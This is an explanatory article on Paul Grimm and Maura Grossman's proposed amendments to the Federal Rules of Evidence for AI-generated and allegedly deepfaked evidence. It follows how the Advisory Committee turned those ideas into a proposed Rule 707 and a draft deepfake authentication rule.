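# Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman's proposals on AI-generated and allegedly fabricated evidence in US federal courts

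## Why did Grimm and Grossman think the evidence rules needed changing?

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what judges and juries in US federal courts may consider. Before using a recording, an email or a computer's output at trial, a party must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims it is. Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman came to believe that the authentication rules work poorly for AI-generated evidence, and worse for evidence that someone may have faked using AI.

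Grimm was a federal magistrate judge and then a district judge in Maryland before he became director of the Bolch Judicial Institute at Duke Law School. Grossman is a lawyer and a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. According to the International Association of Defense Counsel's *Gen AI and the Legal System* (2024), she is best known for technology-assisted review, which she developed with her colleague Gordon Cormack. The method uses machine learning to sort documents in large lawsuits.

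Grimm and Grossman presented their concerns to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, in Minneapolis on October 27, 2023. The chair, Judge Patrick Schiltz, had wanted "more of a thinking meeting than an action meeting," according to the published transcript, *Symposium on Scholars' Suggestions for Amendments, and Issues Raised by Artificial Intelligence*.

### How a party authenticates evidence today

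In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (2025), Grossman and Grimm explain the current rules using the example of a voicemail. A plaintiff offers a threatening message as evidence and claims that the defendant left it, but the defendant denies it.

The plaintiff, as the proponent of the evidence, goes first. Rule 901(a) requires only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the message is what she claims. Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that meets this standard. A witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what it is claimed to be, someone who knows the defendant's voice can identify it, or the jury can compare the message with an undisputed sample. The list is open-ended, and a proponent can combine methods. For evidence produced by a machine or other process, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the proponent describe the process or system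 and show that it "produces an accurate result."

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions of admissibility, and the proponent has to persuade her that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. Authenticity falls under Rule 104(b) instead, because the voicemail is relevant only if the defendant left it, and that rule leaves disputed facts of this kind to the jury. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the voice is probably the defendant's. If not, she excludes the message. Otherwise the jurors hear it, listen to both sides' arguments, and decide whether it is real. If they decide it is fake, they are supposed to disregard it.

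Grossman and Grimm sometimes call this a "preponderance" standard, which can be misleading. A judge who thinks the voicemail is probably fake must still find it sufficiently authenticated if reasonable jurors could conclude that it is probably genuine.

Three other rules matter here. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 702 allows expert testimony only if the party offering it shows the judge that it is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Rule 902 lists items that need no outside proof of authenticity, and since 2017 it has let a knowledgeable person certify some digital evidence in writing instead of testifying in court.

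The bar for authenticity is low because the drafters thought mistakes at this stage would do little harm, according to Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who serves as Reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. They reasoned that a juror who finds an item inauthentic will simply disregard it, Capra explained in a memorandum for the October meeting, printed in the committee's agenda book (2023). Grimm and Grossman dispute that assumption in much of their argument about deepfakes.

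### The slow road to a new rule

Changing a rule takes years. Under the Rules Enabling Act, a proposal starts with the committee and goes through public comment. It then needs approval from the Standing Committee, which reviews proposed changes to all the federal court rules; the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts; and the Supreme Court. Congress reviews it last. Capra's memorandum put the minimum at three years, and Grossman and Grimm think five or six is more usual. Technology can move on in the meantime, which Capra calls the "MySpace problem."

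The time needed to change the rules initially deterred Grimm and Grossman. *The GPTJudge* (Grossman et al., 2023), an article they published in May 2023 with Daniel Brown and Molly Xu of Waterloo, discussed calls to take decisions about the authenticity of audiovisual evidence away from juries. They thought this change would depart too far from the existing framework and take too long to be of practical use. They advised judges to apply the existing rules flexibly, with early disclosure deadlines and a pretrial hearing on any suspect exhibit.

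Five months later they were asking the committee to amend Rule 901(b)(9), and by November 2024 they wanted a new Rule 901(c) as well. Even in 2025, they conceded that lawyers and judges could probably manage with the existing rules. Their case for changing the rules depends on distinguishing between two kinds of evidence.

### Two different disputes about AI

In the first kind, which Grossman and Grimm call acknowledged AI-generated evidence, both sides agree that AI produced the evidence but dispute whether it can be trusted. For example, a rejected job applicant might sue a company for discrimination over a score from its AI screening tool. In the second kind, which they call unacknowledged, one side offers a recording as genuine and the other claims that AI fabricated it. "Disputed evidence" is a plainer name, since the recording may be real. The National Center for State Courts also uses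 the terms. Its *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* is a bench card, a short set of suggested questions for trial judges, and the center offers a companion card for unacknowledged evidence.

The Washington State murder case *State v. Puloka* (2024) involved a dispute over acknowledged AI evidence. The defense wanted the jury to see a bystander's phone video that its expert had sharpened with an AI editing tool. No one accused the defense of forgery, but the expert admitted that he did not know how the tool's makers had trained it or whether anyone had tested its reliability. The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts had not peer-reviewed the method or generally accepted it.

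### What "accurate" leaves out

For evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated, Grimm and Grossman object to the word "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9). A system can produce an accurate result without being reliable. Grimm often gives the example of a broken watch, which is accurate twice a day.

They want courts to distinguish instead between validity and reliability, a distinction that goes back to *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021). A system is valid if it measures or predicts what it is supposed to. A scale, unlike a ruler, is a valid measure of weight. A system is reliable if it does this consistently under substantially similar circumstances, so a reliable scale gives nearly the same reading if you step off and straight back on. A trustworthy system must be both valid and reliable. Courts blur the two because evidence law uses "reliable" to cover both.

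In the rationale they gave the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Grimm and Grossman used the example of facial-recognition software trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned men. Such software typically does well on light-skinned men but may fail on everyone else. A proponent could truthfully testify that it produces accurate results, but that would be weak evidence that it had correctly identified a dark-skinned woman. Grimm and Grossman therefore wanted proponents to show both that a system works in general and that it worked in the particular case, much as Rule 702 already requires of experts.

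They also want judges to use the tests that courts apply to scientific testimony, known as the *Daubert* factors after a 1993 Supreme Court decision. These include whether the method has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and how often it errs. Judges need to consider false positives and false negatives separately, because they can harm different people. Grossman and Grimm cite COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly predicted reoffending twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones. Other researchers have disputed that analysis, and there is no agreed definition of a fair algorithm to settle the matter.

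Another submission in the same agenda book partly explains why Rule 901 would need changing even if Rule 702 already contains the right tests. Rule 702 governs witnesses. Suppose a prosecutor offers a DNA program's conclusion that the sample is 49 million times more likely if the defendant contributed to it, and calls no expert. The printout then has to pass only the easy tests of relevance and authenticity.

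### Why a familiar witness can be fooled

Disputed evidence is the harder problem, and the weak point is the witness who authenticates it. Under Rule 901(b)(5), a person who knows the defendant's voice can authenticate the voicemail by recognizing that voice. This was a sensible test for most of the history of recorded sound, but a voice clone defeats it because the software reproduces the resemblance the witness relies on. An honest witness who has known the defendant for twenty years may correctly recognize her voice in a message she never spoke.

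Deepfakes have deceived people outside court. In 2019 the head of a British energy subsidiary sent nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian account after a call in which a deepfake imitated the voice of his parent company's chief executive.

Experiments suggest that people also struggle to detect fakes of strangers' voices and faces, though some provide stronger evidence than others. Kimberly Mai and colleagues, in *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), found that listeners classified single clips correctly about 70 percent of the time, well above guessing. Hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand improved their accuracy by less than four percentage points. Joel Frank and colleagues (2024) tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China, and found that average accuracy was below 50 percent for images and never passed 60 percent for audio or text.

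A fake can also alter what an eyewitness remembers. In a 2010 experiment by Kimberley Wade and colleagues at the University of Warwick, students did a gambling task together, and some later watched a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating. Nearly half of those who watched it were willing to testify that they had seen the cheating in person, compared with one in ten of those who only heard about it from the researcher. This is a problem for authentication because the fake may have changed the memory of the person best placed to expose it.

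Grossman and Grimm think AI-generated fakes differ from older forgeries in cost and scale, so they are not persuaded by critics who say courts have always coped with forgery. A good forgery used to take skill and time, but now almost anyone can make a convincing fake for free in under five minutes. Detection software has lagged behind. According to OpenAI's own 2024 figures, its image detector caught 98 percent of pictures from its own generator but only 5 to 10 percent of pictures from competitors' tools. Anyone who suspects a fake will therefore often need a forensic expert, which many litigants, especially criminal defendants, cannot afford.

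### Why jurors may not be able to forget a fake

If the defendant does find an expert who testifies that the voicemail is synthetic, and the plaintiff's witness swears that it is real, a reasonable jury could believe either one. Under Rule 104(b), the jurors must then decide whether the voicemail is real. Grossman and Grimm call this a "catch 22" because the jurors have to hear the threat to decide whether they should have heard it.

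That would be harmless if jurors could put the recording out of their minds, as the drafters supposed, but Grimm and Grossman doubt that they can. They cite a finding that jurors who get video along with oral testimony are 650 percent more likely to retain the information, though this applies to video in general, not just fakes. Research on the "continued influence effect" is more relevant. Researchers have found that false information keeps shaping people's reasoning after they receive a correction. Similarly, when an athletic director at a Maryland high school made a fake recording of his principal uttering racist and antisemitic remarks, some people who knew it was fake stayed angry because the words had stayed with them.

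Grossman and Grimm infer from related research that instructing jurors to disregard a fake recording will probably fail. None of the experiments they describe tested this directly, by giving mock jurors a recording, persuading them that it was fake and then telling them to disregard it. The inference is reasonable, though, and it is enough to put the burden of proof back on anyone who thinks that mistakenly admitting fake evidence does little harm.

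Rule 403 lets a judge keep unfairly prejudicial evidence from the jury, but it is hard to apply to a disputed recording because the rule covers "relevant" evidence and the jury has yet to decide whether the recording is relevant. Grossman and Grimm suggest a way around this through *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), in which the Supreme Court treated Rule 403 as a safeguard even where the jury decides whether a defendant committed an earlier act. *Huddleston* did not involve fabricated recordings, however, and a court could decline to extend it. Even if a judge did extend it, Rule 403 requires the danger of unfair prejudice to "substantially" outweigh the evidence's probative value. The more a recording would prove if it were real, the more prejudice the opponent has to show, and people have the most reason to fake recordings that would prove a lot.

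### When real recordings get called fake

Grimm and Grossman also worry that real evidence will be rejected as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the way public awareness of deepfakes helps dishonest people dismiss true recordings. At least two defendants charged over the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol suggested that video evidence against them might be manipulated. In a suit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that a recorded 2016 statement by Elon Musk about the safety of self-driving could be a deepfake. The judge was not persuaded and ordered Musk to give a deposition.

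Judges saw through these attempts, so the cases are better evidence that people will try the tactic than that it works. But police and the public can mistake real evidence for fake. In 2021 Pennsylvania authorities arrested a woman on the theory that she had faked images of her daughter's cheerleading rivals drinking and vaping. A court later convicted her of harassment for sending the messages, but the images were real. In *The GPTJudge*, Grossman and colleagues also worry that jurors who stop trusting their own eyes and ears may fall back on stereotypes or on which lawyer they like.

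The committee saw a tension between this and the first concern. Capra warned that deepfakes could lead to blanket claims of forgery and an authenticity hearing for virtually every video. A federal judge had already held in *United States v. Safavian* (2006) that a mere allegation of fabrication is no basis for excluding electronic records. Grimm and his coauthors took the same position in a 2013 article on social media, writing that judges should admit plausibly authenticated evidence if the opponent offers only speculation against it. Both of his proposals with Grossman likewise require an opponent who alleges a deepfake to support the claim with facts.

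## How would their change to Rule 901(b)(9) work, and what became of it?

Grimm and Grossman sent the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules three successive rewrites of Rule 901(b)(9), the provision on output from a process or system. The first appears in the committee's October 2023 agenda book, the second in its *Agenda for Committee Meeting* (2024) for April 19, 2024, and the third in its November 2024 agenda book (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2024).

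| Version | Standard for any process or system | When extra proof applies | Extra proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | "an accurate result" | Never | None |
| October 2023 | "a reliable result" | The proponent concedes that AI generated the item, or there is "a factual basis for suspecting" it | Describe the software or program; show reliable results "in this instance" |
| April 2024 | "a valid and reliable result" | The proponent "concedes" that AI generated the item | Describe the software or program; show valid and reliable results "in this instance" |
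| November 2024 | "a valid and reliable result" | The proponent "acknowledges" that AI generated the item | Describe the training data as well as the software or program; show valid and reliable results "in this instance" |

### What each change would do

Dropping "accurate" would have affected every process or system, from a speed camera to a facial-recognition program. In 2023 Grimm and Grossman proposed "reliable" instead because, they said, computer scientists use it to mean both valid and reliable. Six months later they used both "valid" and "reliable" in their proposed rule. They also asked the committee to replace "accurate" in Rule 902(13), which lets a qualified person certify machine records in writing.

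The extra proof would have applied only to AI. The requirement to show good results "in this instance" probably matters more than the choice of adjective. If the developer of the facial-recognition software tested it on 100 photographs, and it got the 90 showing light-skinned men right and the other ten wrong, the developer could truthfully report 90 percent accuracy. That figure would be worthless if the disputed photograph showed a dark-skinned woman, and a proponent who had to show valid results for her photograph could not rely on it.

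The text did not include a requirement about training data until November 2024. This requirement could be hard to meet, because a proponent who bought the software may be unable to find out what its makers trained it on. It still would not give the other side access to the system. One committee member thought that letting the opponent test the AI would be the most useful protection, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 19, 2024* (2024). Judge Schiltz replied that trade secrets often prevent such testing, and that requiring it could keep out crucial evidence such as DNA results.

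The 2023 version also covered items merely suspected of coming from AI. In the printed text, the "proponent" supplies the grounds for suspicion. This is almost certainly a mistake for "opponent," since parties do not usually cast doubt on their own exhibits. Capra, the Reporter, read it as "opponent" in his comments, and Grimm and Grossman wrote in their explanation that they expected the party opposing a suspected deepfake to provide facts.

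This trigger was flawed because a man who says he filmed a fight on his phone cannot describe an AI program he says was never used. By April 2024, Grimm and Grossman had moved disputes over whether AI was used into a separate Rule 901(c) and kept 901(b)(9) for evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated.

That wording let the proponent decide whether the extra proof was required. A committee member suggested replacing "if the proponent concedes" with "if the court finds," which is how the evidence rules generally work. Grimm and Grossman changed "concedes" to "acknowledges" in November, but a party who used AI could still have avoided the extra proof under this provision by declining to admit it.

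A proponent could also have avoided the amendment's requirements by arguing that other evidence, such as a knowledgeable witness, satisfied Rule 901(a). Rule 901(b) is a list of examples, and Grimm and Grossman described their amendment as identifying "a sufficient means" of authenticating AI evidence. A judge might well have insisted on the AI provision anyway, but the wording did not require her to.

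### Trying the proposal on *Puloka*

*Puloka*, the Washington murder case about an AI-enhanced phone video, shows what the proposal would have required in practice. The defense expert had used a program from Topaz Labs to increase the video's resolution, sharpen it and smooth its edges. He did not know whether the program used generative AI. The prosecution's forensic analyst testified that it had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the original contained, and had changed the shape and color of some objects.

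The state court excluded the video under the *Frye* test, which requires a method to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. Federal judges apply Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors instead, and general acceptance is only one of those factors.

Under the April 2024 version of Rule 901(b)(9), the defense would have had to describe the Topaz software and show that it produced valid and reliable results on this video. The expert could say what the program did, so he might have been able to describe it adequately. He would not have been able to give the description the November version required, because he knew nothing about the training data.

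He would have struggled to show validity under either version, because the expert could not cite any testing and the prosecution had evidence that the program added detail that was not in the original footage. One possible test would be to blur sharp footage, run it through the software and compare the result with the original.

But Rule 901 sets such a low bar that one favorable study by the manufacturer might have been enough to satisfy Grimm and Grossman's amendment, even if most forensic analysts rejected the method. The video would still have failed under *Frye*. In federal court, the defense would also have had to persuade the judge under Rule 702 that the method was reliable, because it was offering the video through an expert.

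Capra thought Rule 702 gave judges ample authority to exclude evidence like this. He described the problem as "function creep," the use of software for a purpose its makers did not really intend. *Puloka* illustrates well the questions Grimm and Grossman want judges to ask, but it is weak evidence that judges need a new rule to ask them.

### Why Capra wanted reliability somewhere else

In November 2024 Capra called the proposal concise and well crafted, and "at the very least, a great starting point" if the committee decided to address AI. But he objected to its vocabulary and, more seriously, to its placement in the rules.

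He doubted that the distinction between validity and reliability was worth drawing, since Rule 702 uses only "reliable". Grimm and Grossman replied that judges have to consider both, and that the technical terms make this clearer. The symposium transcript, as quoted in EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, illustrates the difference with target shooting, where someone who keeps hitting the same wrong spot is reliable but not valid.

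In their written submission, Grimm and Grossman defined reliable evidence as evidence that produces "consistently accurate results." By that definition, anything reliable is also valid, so Capra could fairly say that the word "valid" added little.

He also defended "accurate." Machine-learning researchers routinely measure accuracy as the share of predictions that a model gets right, so a broken watch has a very low score. Grimm and Grossman answered that "valid" and "reliable" are less ambiguous and are the terms scientists use. Capra noticed that their definitions of both words relied on "accurate." His own fallback draft, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) received that November, used "reliable" throughout and kept the requirements about training data and results in the particular case. On the main standard, it returned to Grimm and Grossman's wording of October 2023.

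The objection about placement was more serious. Capra argued that authenticity concerns whether an item is what the proponent says it is, and that an authentic item can be completely unreliable. For example, someone who wants to prove that ChatGPT invented a fact has no interest in showing that its results are reliable. Schiltz agreed that requiring reliability in an authentication rule was "mixing apples and oranges."

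Grimm and Grossman answered that AI evidence is by definition the product of a process or system, which Rule 901(b)(9) already covers, and that it must be both valid and reliable to be authentic. The existing text gives them some support because it already requires accuracy. Capra conceded that this requirement probably belonged elsewhere but thought it would be hard to remove now. Judge John Bates, who then chaired the Standing Committee, doubted that the committee could leave 901(b)(9) alone while it contained the word "accurate". The ChatGPT example also weakens their proposal less than it seems to, because the methods in Rule 901(b) are only examples. A witness who saw the false answer on a screen could authenticate it without vouching for the software.

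Capra's point about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Authentication rules use the low sufficiency standard, and Grimm and Grossman did not propose changing it for 901(b)(9). Their 2023 explanation said the judge should assess whether AI evidence is more likely than not authentic, but they never put that test in the proposed rule's text. So the amendment would have required proponents to address more subjects, but not to persuade the judge on any of them. A judge who thought an AI program was probably unreliable might still have had to find its output authenticated.

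Rebecca Wexler, a law professor at Berkeley, asked why the extra requirements should apply only to AI, when a programmer can write ordinary software that fails once in every hundred runs. Grimm and Grossman replied that AI is "a game changer" and that changing authentication rules incrementally is prudent. They also noted that Rules 901 and 902 have always included special provisions for particular kinds of evidence.

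### From Rule 901 to proposed Rule 707

Andrea Roth, another Berkeley law professor, had offered the committee an alternative at the same October 2023 meeting. She suggested extending Rule 702 to any machine output that the rule would cover if a human expert testified to it. Her example was a DNA printout offered without an expert. She was also concerned that the other side cannot cross-examine a program.

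By April 2024 Roth had drafted an addition to Rule 702 that would require the proponent to show that the system had proved reliable in substantially similar conditions, and that the opponent had reasonable access to the inputs and data. Capra was reluctant to amend Rule 702 so soon after its 2023 revision, so he drafted a separate Rule 707 that would apply the existing Rule 702 requirements to machine output.

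Several committee members preferred this approach, though Schiltz feared that a broad version would overwhelm trials. He said that it would apply even to blood-alcohol tests and that an opponent could demand a full *Daubert* analysis of routine results. Roth replied that courts had long ago reviewed and accepted basic devices such as radar guns. Capra's November draft exempted basic scientific instruments and routinely used commercial software.

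The committee approved a revised version in spring 2025, and the Standing Committee agreed to publish it. The proposed rule covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence coming from a witness. The judge may admit such evidence only if it satisfies Rule 702(a) through (d), with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The proponent would have to persuade the judge that the output more likely than not meets each of those requirements, which supplies the burden of proof that Grimm and Grossman's amendment lacked.

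Much of what Grimm and Grossman wanted judges to examine reappeared in the explanatory note that Capra drafted for Rule 707 in November 2024. He suggested that judges consider whether the training data represents the population involved in the case and whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances. For example, if a DNA sample is small and contains DNA from several people who may be related, the proponent should show that the software works on samples like that.

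Capra treated Rule 707 as a replacement for the change to 901(b)(9). He labeled his fallback draft of the authentication rule "assuming no addition of Rule 707," because adopting both would subject the same printout to two reliability tests with different burdens of proof. Once the committee chose Rule 707, the revision of 901(b)(9) lost most of its purpose, and the word "accurate" stayed in the rule. A party offering machine output would still have to authenticate it separately.

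### The January 2026 letter and the public comments

The comment period on Rule 707 ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). In January 2026, after many critical comments had come in, Grimm and Grossman wrote a four-page letter supporting the rule. eDiscovery Today's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a Supporting Letter* summarizes the letter.

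They presented Rule 707 as the answer to a third problem, separate from the two they had tried to solve through Rule 901. Courts needed to know what standard evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated must meet, and what kind of witness can lay the foundation for it. They argued that Rule 702 suits evidence that depends on technical processes few jurors understand, and that judges and lawyers already know how to use it. They also argued that writing new standards would take too long while the technology kept changing.

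They thought Rule 707 would also close a loophole. A party can now call someone who knows how to operate an AI program but knows nothing about its development, testing or error rates. Under the new rule, such a witness would not be enough, and a written certification under Rule 902(13) would be enough only if it also met Rule 702's reliability requirements. They did not expect a full *Daubert* hearing in every case, because judges can use early disclosure and pretrial motions to keep disputes manageable.

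They shared the critics' complaint that the proposal does not define "machine-generated." They recommended a definition modeled on Maryland Rule 2-504.3, which covers "computer-generated evidence" and lists exclusions, and thought the term "artificial intelligence" would cause the least confusion. But Timothy Lau of the Federal Judicial Center had warned the committee in April 2024 that AI might be impossible to define. Roth preferred "computer-generated conclusions," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

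Critics worried that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers to do without experts. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's goals but predicted, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the rule's text would let in more unreliable evidence. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) argued that experts matter even more when technology is new, and quoted Grimm, Grossman and Cormack's 2021 article on the need to hear from data scientists and developers. It warned that if a lay witness presents the output instead, defense counsel will probably have to expose the output's weaknesses.

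Roth responded that "the status quo already allows" AI evidence without an expert. She is right about the current rules, and a proponent who had to satisfy Rule 702 would often need an expert's help anyway. But the expert might give that help in an affidavit or at a pretrial hearing, so the jury would see only a printout, with no expert at trial to cross-examine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) acknowledges this concern. It recommends that judges consider instructing jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is either reliable or unreliable.

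Other commenters disagreed about how much new law was necessary. Jon Polenberg, of the law firm Becker (2026), urged the committee to keep using the existing rules. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) wanted Rule 707 to name factors such as training data, validation and error rates, so that judges would not have to infer them from a cross-reference to Rule 702. Grimm and Grossman had tried to write training data into Rule 901(b)(9) in November 2024. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments by the time it met on May 7. It had to decide whether to revise Rule 707, publish it again or study it further.

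## How would their new Rule 901(c) work, and why did the committee draft a different one?

Capra (2024) recorded in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that in October 2023 Grimm and Grossman saw no need for a higher standard of proof in deepfake disputes. Six months later they proposed a separate Rule 901(c), which would have let a judge keep a suspected fake from the jury even if a reasonable juror could believe it.

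The text that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered in April 2024 covered any "computer-generated or other electronic evidence" whose authenticity a party challenges. The challenger would first have to show the judge that the item was more likely than not fabricated, or altered in whole or in part. The judge could then admit it only if the proponent showed that its probative value outweighed its prejudicial effect on the challenger. If the challenger failed to show fabrication or alteration, the ordinary rules would apply and the jury would decide whether the item was real.

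The text did not mention AI, so it would have covered a recording that someone had spliced together by hand as well as a voice clone.

### Why they chose a balancing test

The second step follows from Grimm and Grossman's doubt that jurors can forget a recording once they decide it is fake. In deciding whether to let them hear it, the judge must weigh how much it would prove against how much damage it would do.

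Rule 403 already lets judges weigh probative value against unfair prejudice, but it favors admission, since they may exclude evidence only if the prejudice substantially outweighs the value. Grimm and Grossman's rule would have put the burden on the proponent and dropped the word "substantially," so a recording whose value and prejudice were about equal would have stayed out. Federal judges already use this test under Rule 609(a)(1)(B), which governs when prosecutors may use a past conviction to attack the credibility of a defendant who testifies.

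Putting the test into Rule 901 would also have spared judges the question of whether Rule 403 reaches a disputed recording at all.

### What was wrong with the design

Capra disliked this proposal too, EDRM reported. One difficulty is that the initial burden of proof is high. A defendant who says that a voicemail is a voice clone would have to persuade the judge that it probably is one, using detection tools that often fail and experts she may be unable to afford, while the plaintiff may have the phone and the original file. If the judge finds it equally likely that the voicemail is real or fake, the new rule does not help the defendant.

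Grimm and Grossman demanded a lot of the opponent because they did not want anyone to be able to hold up a trial by calling a genuine recording fake. But a rule can screen out speculation without requiring proof of forgery. Capra gave the example of a witness who says that a video shows him at the bank on a day when he was in the hospital. A judge can look into that, whether or not it makes forgery more likely than not. Grimm and Grossman appear to have accepted the point, since a later version of their 901(c) seems to have kept the balancing test but required the opponent to show only that a reasonable jury could find fabrication or alteration.

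The balancing test also creates a problem once the judge has found that the voicemail is probably fake. A fake voicemail proves nothing about what the defendant said, so it is hard to see what could weigh in favor of admitting it. Either she excludes it almost automatically, which makes the second step unnecessary, or she lets the jury hear something she has just found to be a probable forgery.

The best defense of Grimm and Grossman's proposal is that a recording found "probably fake" can still have a 45 percent chance of being real. If it is the only evidence of a serious threat, excluding it could make the plaintiff lose her case, and a balancing test lets the judge consider that. This defense is stronger with the lower threshold at the first step, because the judge then reaches the balancing test without having found that the recording is probably fake.

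Neither version specifies, though, that judges should discount probative value by the chance that the evidence is forged. When courts apply Rule 403, they often measure probative value on the assumption that the jury will believe the evidence. A judge who did the same under Rule 901(c) would find that a very convincing fake threat had very high probative value, and the test would not work as intended.

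The word "altered" is also a problem because it covers routine edits. People crop photographs and trim recordings, and phones automatically sharpen and compress them. An opponent could easily prove that a clip had been altered "in part" and so force the proponent to justify it.

Here too, Grimm and Grossman's balancing test offers only partial protection. Brightening a photograph does not usually prejudice anyone, but their text did not require the prejudice to come from the alteration. A genuine video of a brutal assault is highly prejudicial whether or not someone has cropped it, and the crop would have subjected the prosecutor to a stricter test than Rule 403. Limiting the rule to material alterations would have fixed most of this.

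In April 2024 the committee declined to adopt the proposals, according to Georgetown Law Technology Review's *AI Is Coming, But the Rules Aren't Ready*. By then Capra had sketched most of the draft that would replace Grimm and Grossman's Rule 901(c).

### Where the committee's version came from

In a 2024 essay, Capra examined two rival proposals and took something from each. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, wanted judges to decide whether each piece of audiovisual evidence was more likely than not authentic, and to instruct jurors to accept admitted evidence as genuine. Capra objected that courts had been handling video evidence for about a century, and that jurors who knew about deepfakes might judge a video for themselves despite the instruction. He suggested keeping the higher standard for judges but leaving jurors free to disbelieve admitted evidence, as they can disbelieve an expert.

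John LaMonaca had proposed letting a party demand a hearing at which the proponent of photographic evidence would have to corroborate it with additional sources. Capra thought it wasteful to require this for every surveillance video and wedding photograph. He preferred to require more of the proponent only after the opponent had produced some evidence of a deepfake. The Colorado Court of Appeals had taken a similar approach in *Gonzales* in 2019. It refused to impose restrictive authentication rules where there was "no colorable claim of alteration," but thought that courts should usually examine the evidence more closely once someone plausibly claimed it had been altered.

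Capra's first full draft of a committee rule, in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' November 2024 agenda book, combined these ideas. Once the opponent shows that a jury "reasonably could find" that AI has altered or fabricated the evidence, the proponent must show that it is more likely than not authentic before the judge may admit it. The committee supported developing a deepfake rule at its meeting that month, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024).

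Capra's draft keeps much of Grimm and Grossman's version. A bare accusation of fabrication is still not enough, the party opposing the evidence must still make the first showing, and a successful challenge still moves the question from the jury to the judge. Capra also kept their description of the evidence covered, "computer-generated or other electronic evidence." He replaced their balancing test with a single question for the judge, whether the item is probably real. If she is unsure, the party offering the item cannot use it.

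The committee's standard is better suited to an authentication rule. It also avoids the odd result of a judge finding that evidence is probably fake and then having to weigh its merits. But it is less flexible, because a recording that would decide the case has to meet the same standard as one that hardly matters.

In May 2025 the committee did not publish the draft for comment but kept it on its agenda to have a rule ready if problems arose, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains.

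### From "altered" to "generative AI"

The draft has since become longer and narrower in scope. It no longer includes the word "altered," and a challenger now has to show that generative AI fabricated the item "in whole or in part," which still covers a genuine recording with one synthetic sentence inserted.

The word "generative" reflects Delfino's influence. She had complained that the committee dismissed her original proposal "out of hand," according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. In April 2025, Delfino (2025) sent the committee a revised proposal. She argued that a rule about "artificial intelligence" in general would invite challenges to legitimate tools such as a filter that sharpens security footage or software that transcribes speech. In an April 2026 memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra (2026) credits her with persuading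 the committee.

A member of the Standing Committee asked whether the rule should cover every kind of AI, since other systems might also produce fakes. Capra replied that it was better to cover somewhat too little than to impose needless costs, and that standard tools would more easily catch fakes made with older AI. This choice is reasonable, but it leaves some fakes outside the rule. If the defendant can show that someone used ordinary editing software to assemble the voicemail from snippets of her real voice, the committee's draft does not help her, though Grimm and Grossman's April 2024 text would have. She may also be sure that a recording is false without knowing how it was made.

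The draft is broad in other ways. It covers text and documents as well as sound and pictures, because it defines generative AI as a system that creates "derived synthetic content" of any of these kinds. Capra took that definition from a 2023 executive order after failing to find one in a federal statute. The draft also covers items that are self-authenticating under Rule 902, such as newspapers, because a proponent might otherwise use that rule to avoid the higher standard.

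### Notice, and the problem of the honest witness

An opponent who plans to present evidence of fabrication would have to give "reasonable pretrial notice" so that the other side can respond before trial. Capra considered a fixed deadline, such as 30 days before trial, but chose a flexible requirement because signs of a fake can turn up at any time and he expected exceptions to soon become the norm. He modeled it on the notice provisions in Rules 404(b) and 807. A judge could excuse late notice if, for example, the other side first produced a recording during the trial to contradict a witness.

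The accompanying note makes a bigger change than the notice provision does. Once the opponent has made the first showing, the proponent cannot rely only on matching one of the examples in Rule 901(b). Testimony from a witness with knowledge "will not ordinarily prove more likely than not" that the item is authentic, because the witness may honestly believe a deepfake is real.

*Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia, shows what this would change. In a dispute over a settlement, the defendant claimed that a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. The court held a hearing and found the recording authentic because someone who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Capra thought that such an identification could satisfy the present standard, but that the standard was too low because a voice clone can fool a witness who knows the voice.

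His reasoning is convincing for a witness who recognizes a voice, but weaker for one who was in the room when the defendant made the call. She might be lying, but a clone could not have fooled her in the same way. The note treats both as witnesses with knowledge, and only the word "ordinarily" lets a judge distinguish between them. A judge would do well to ask how the witness knows before deciding how much weight to give her testimony.

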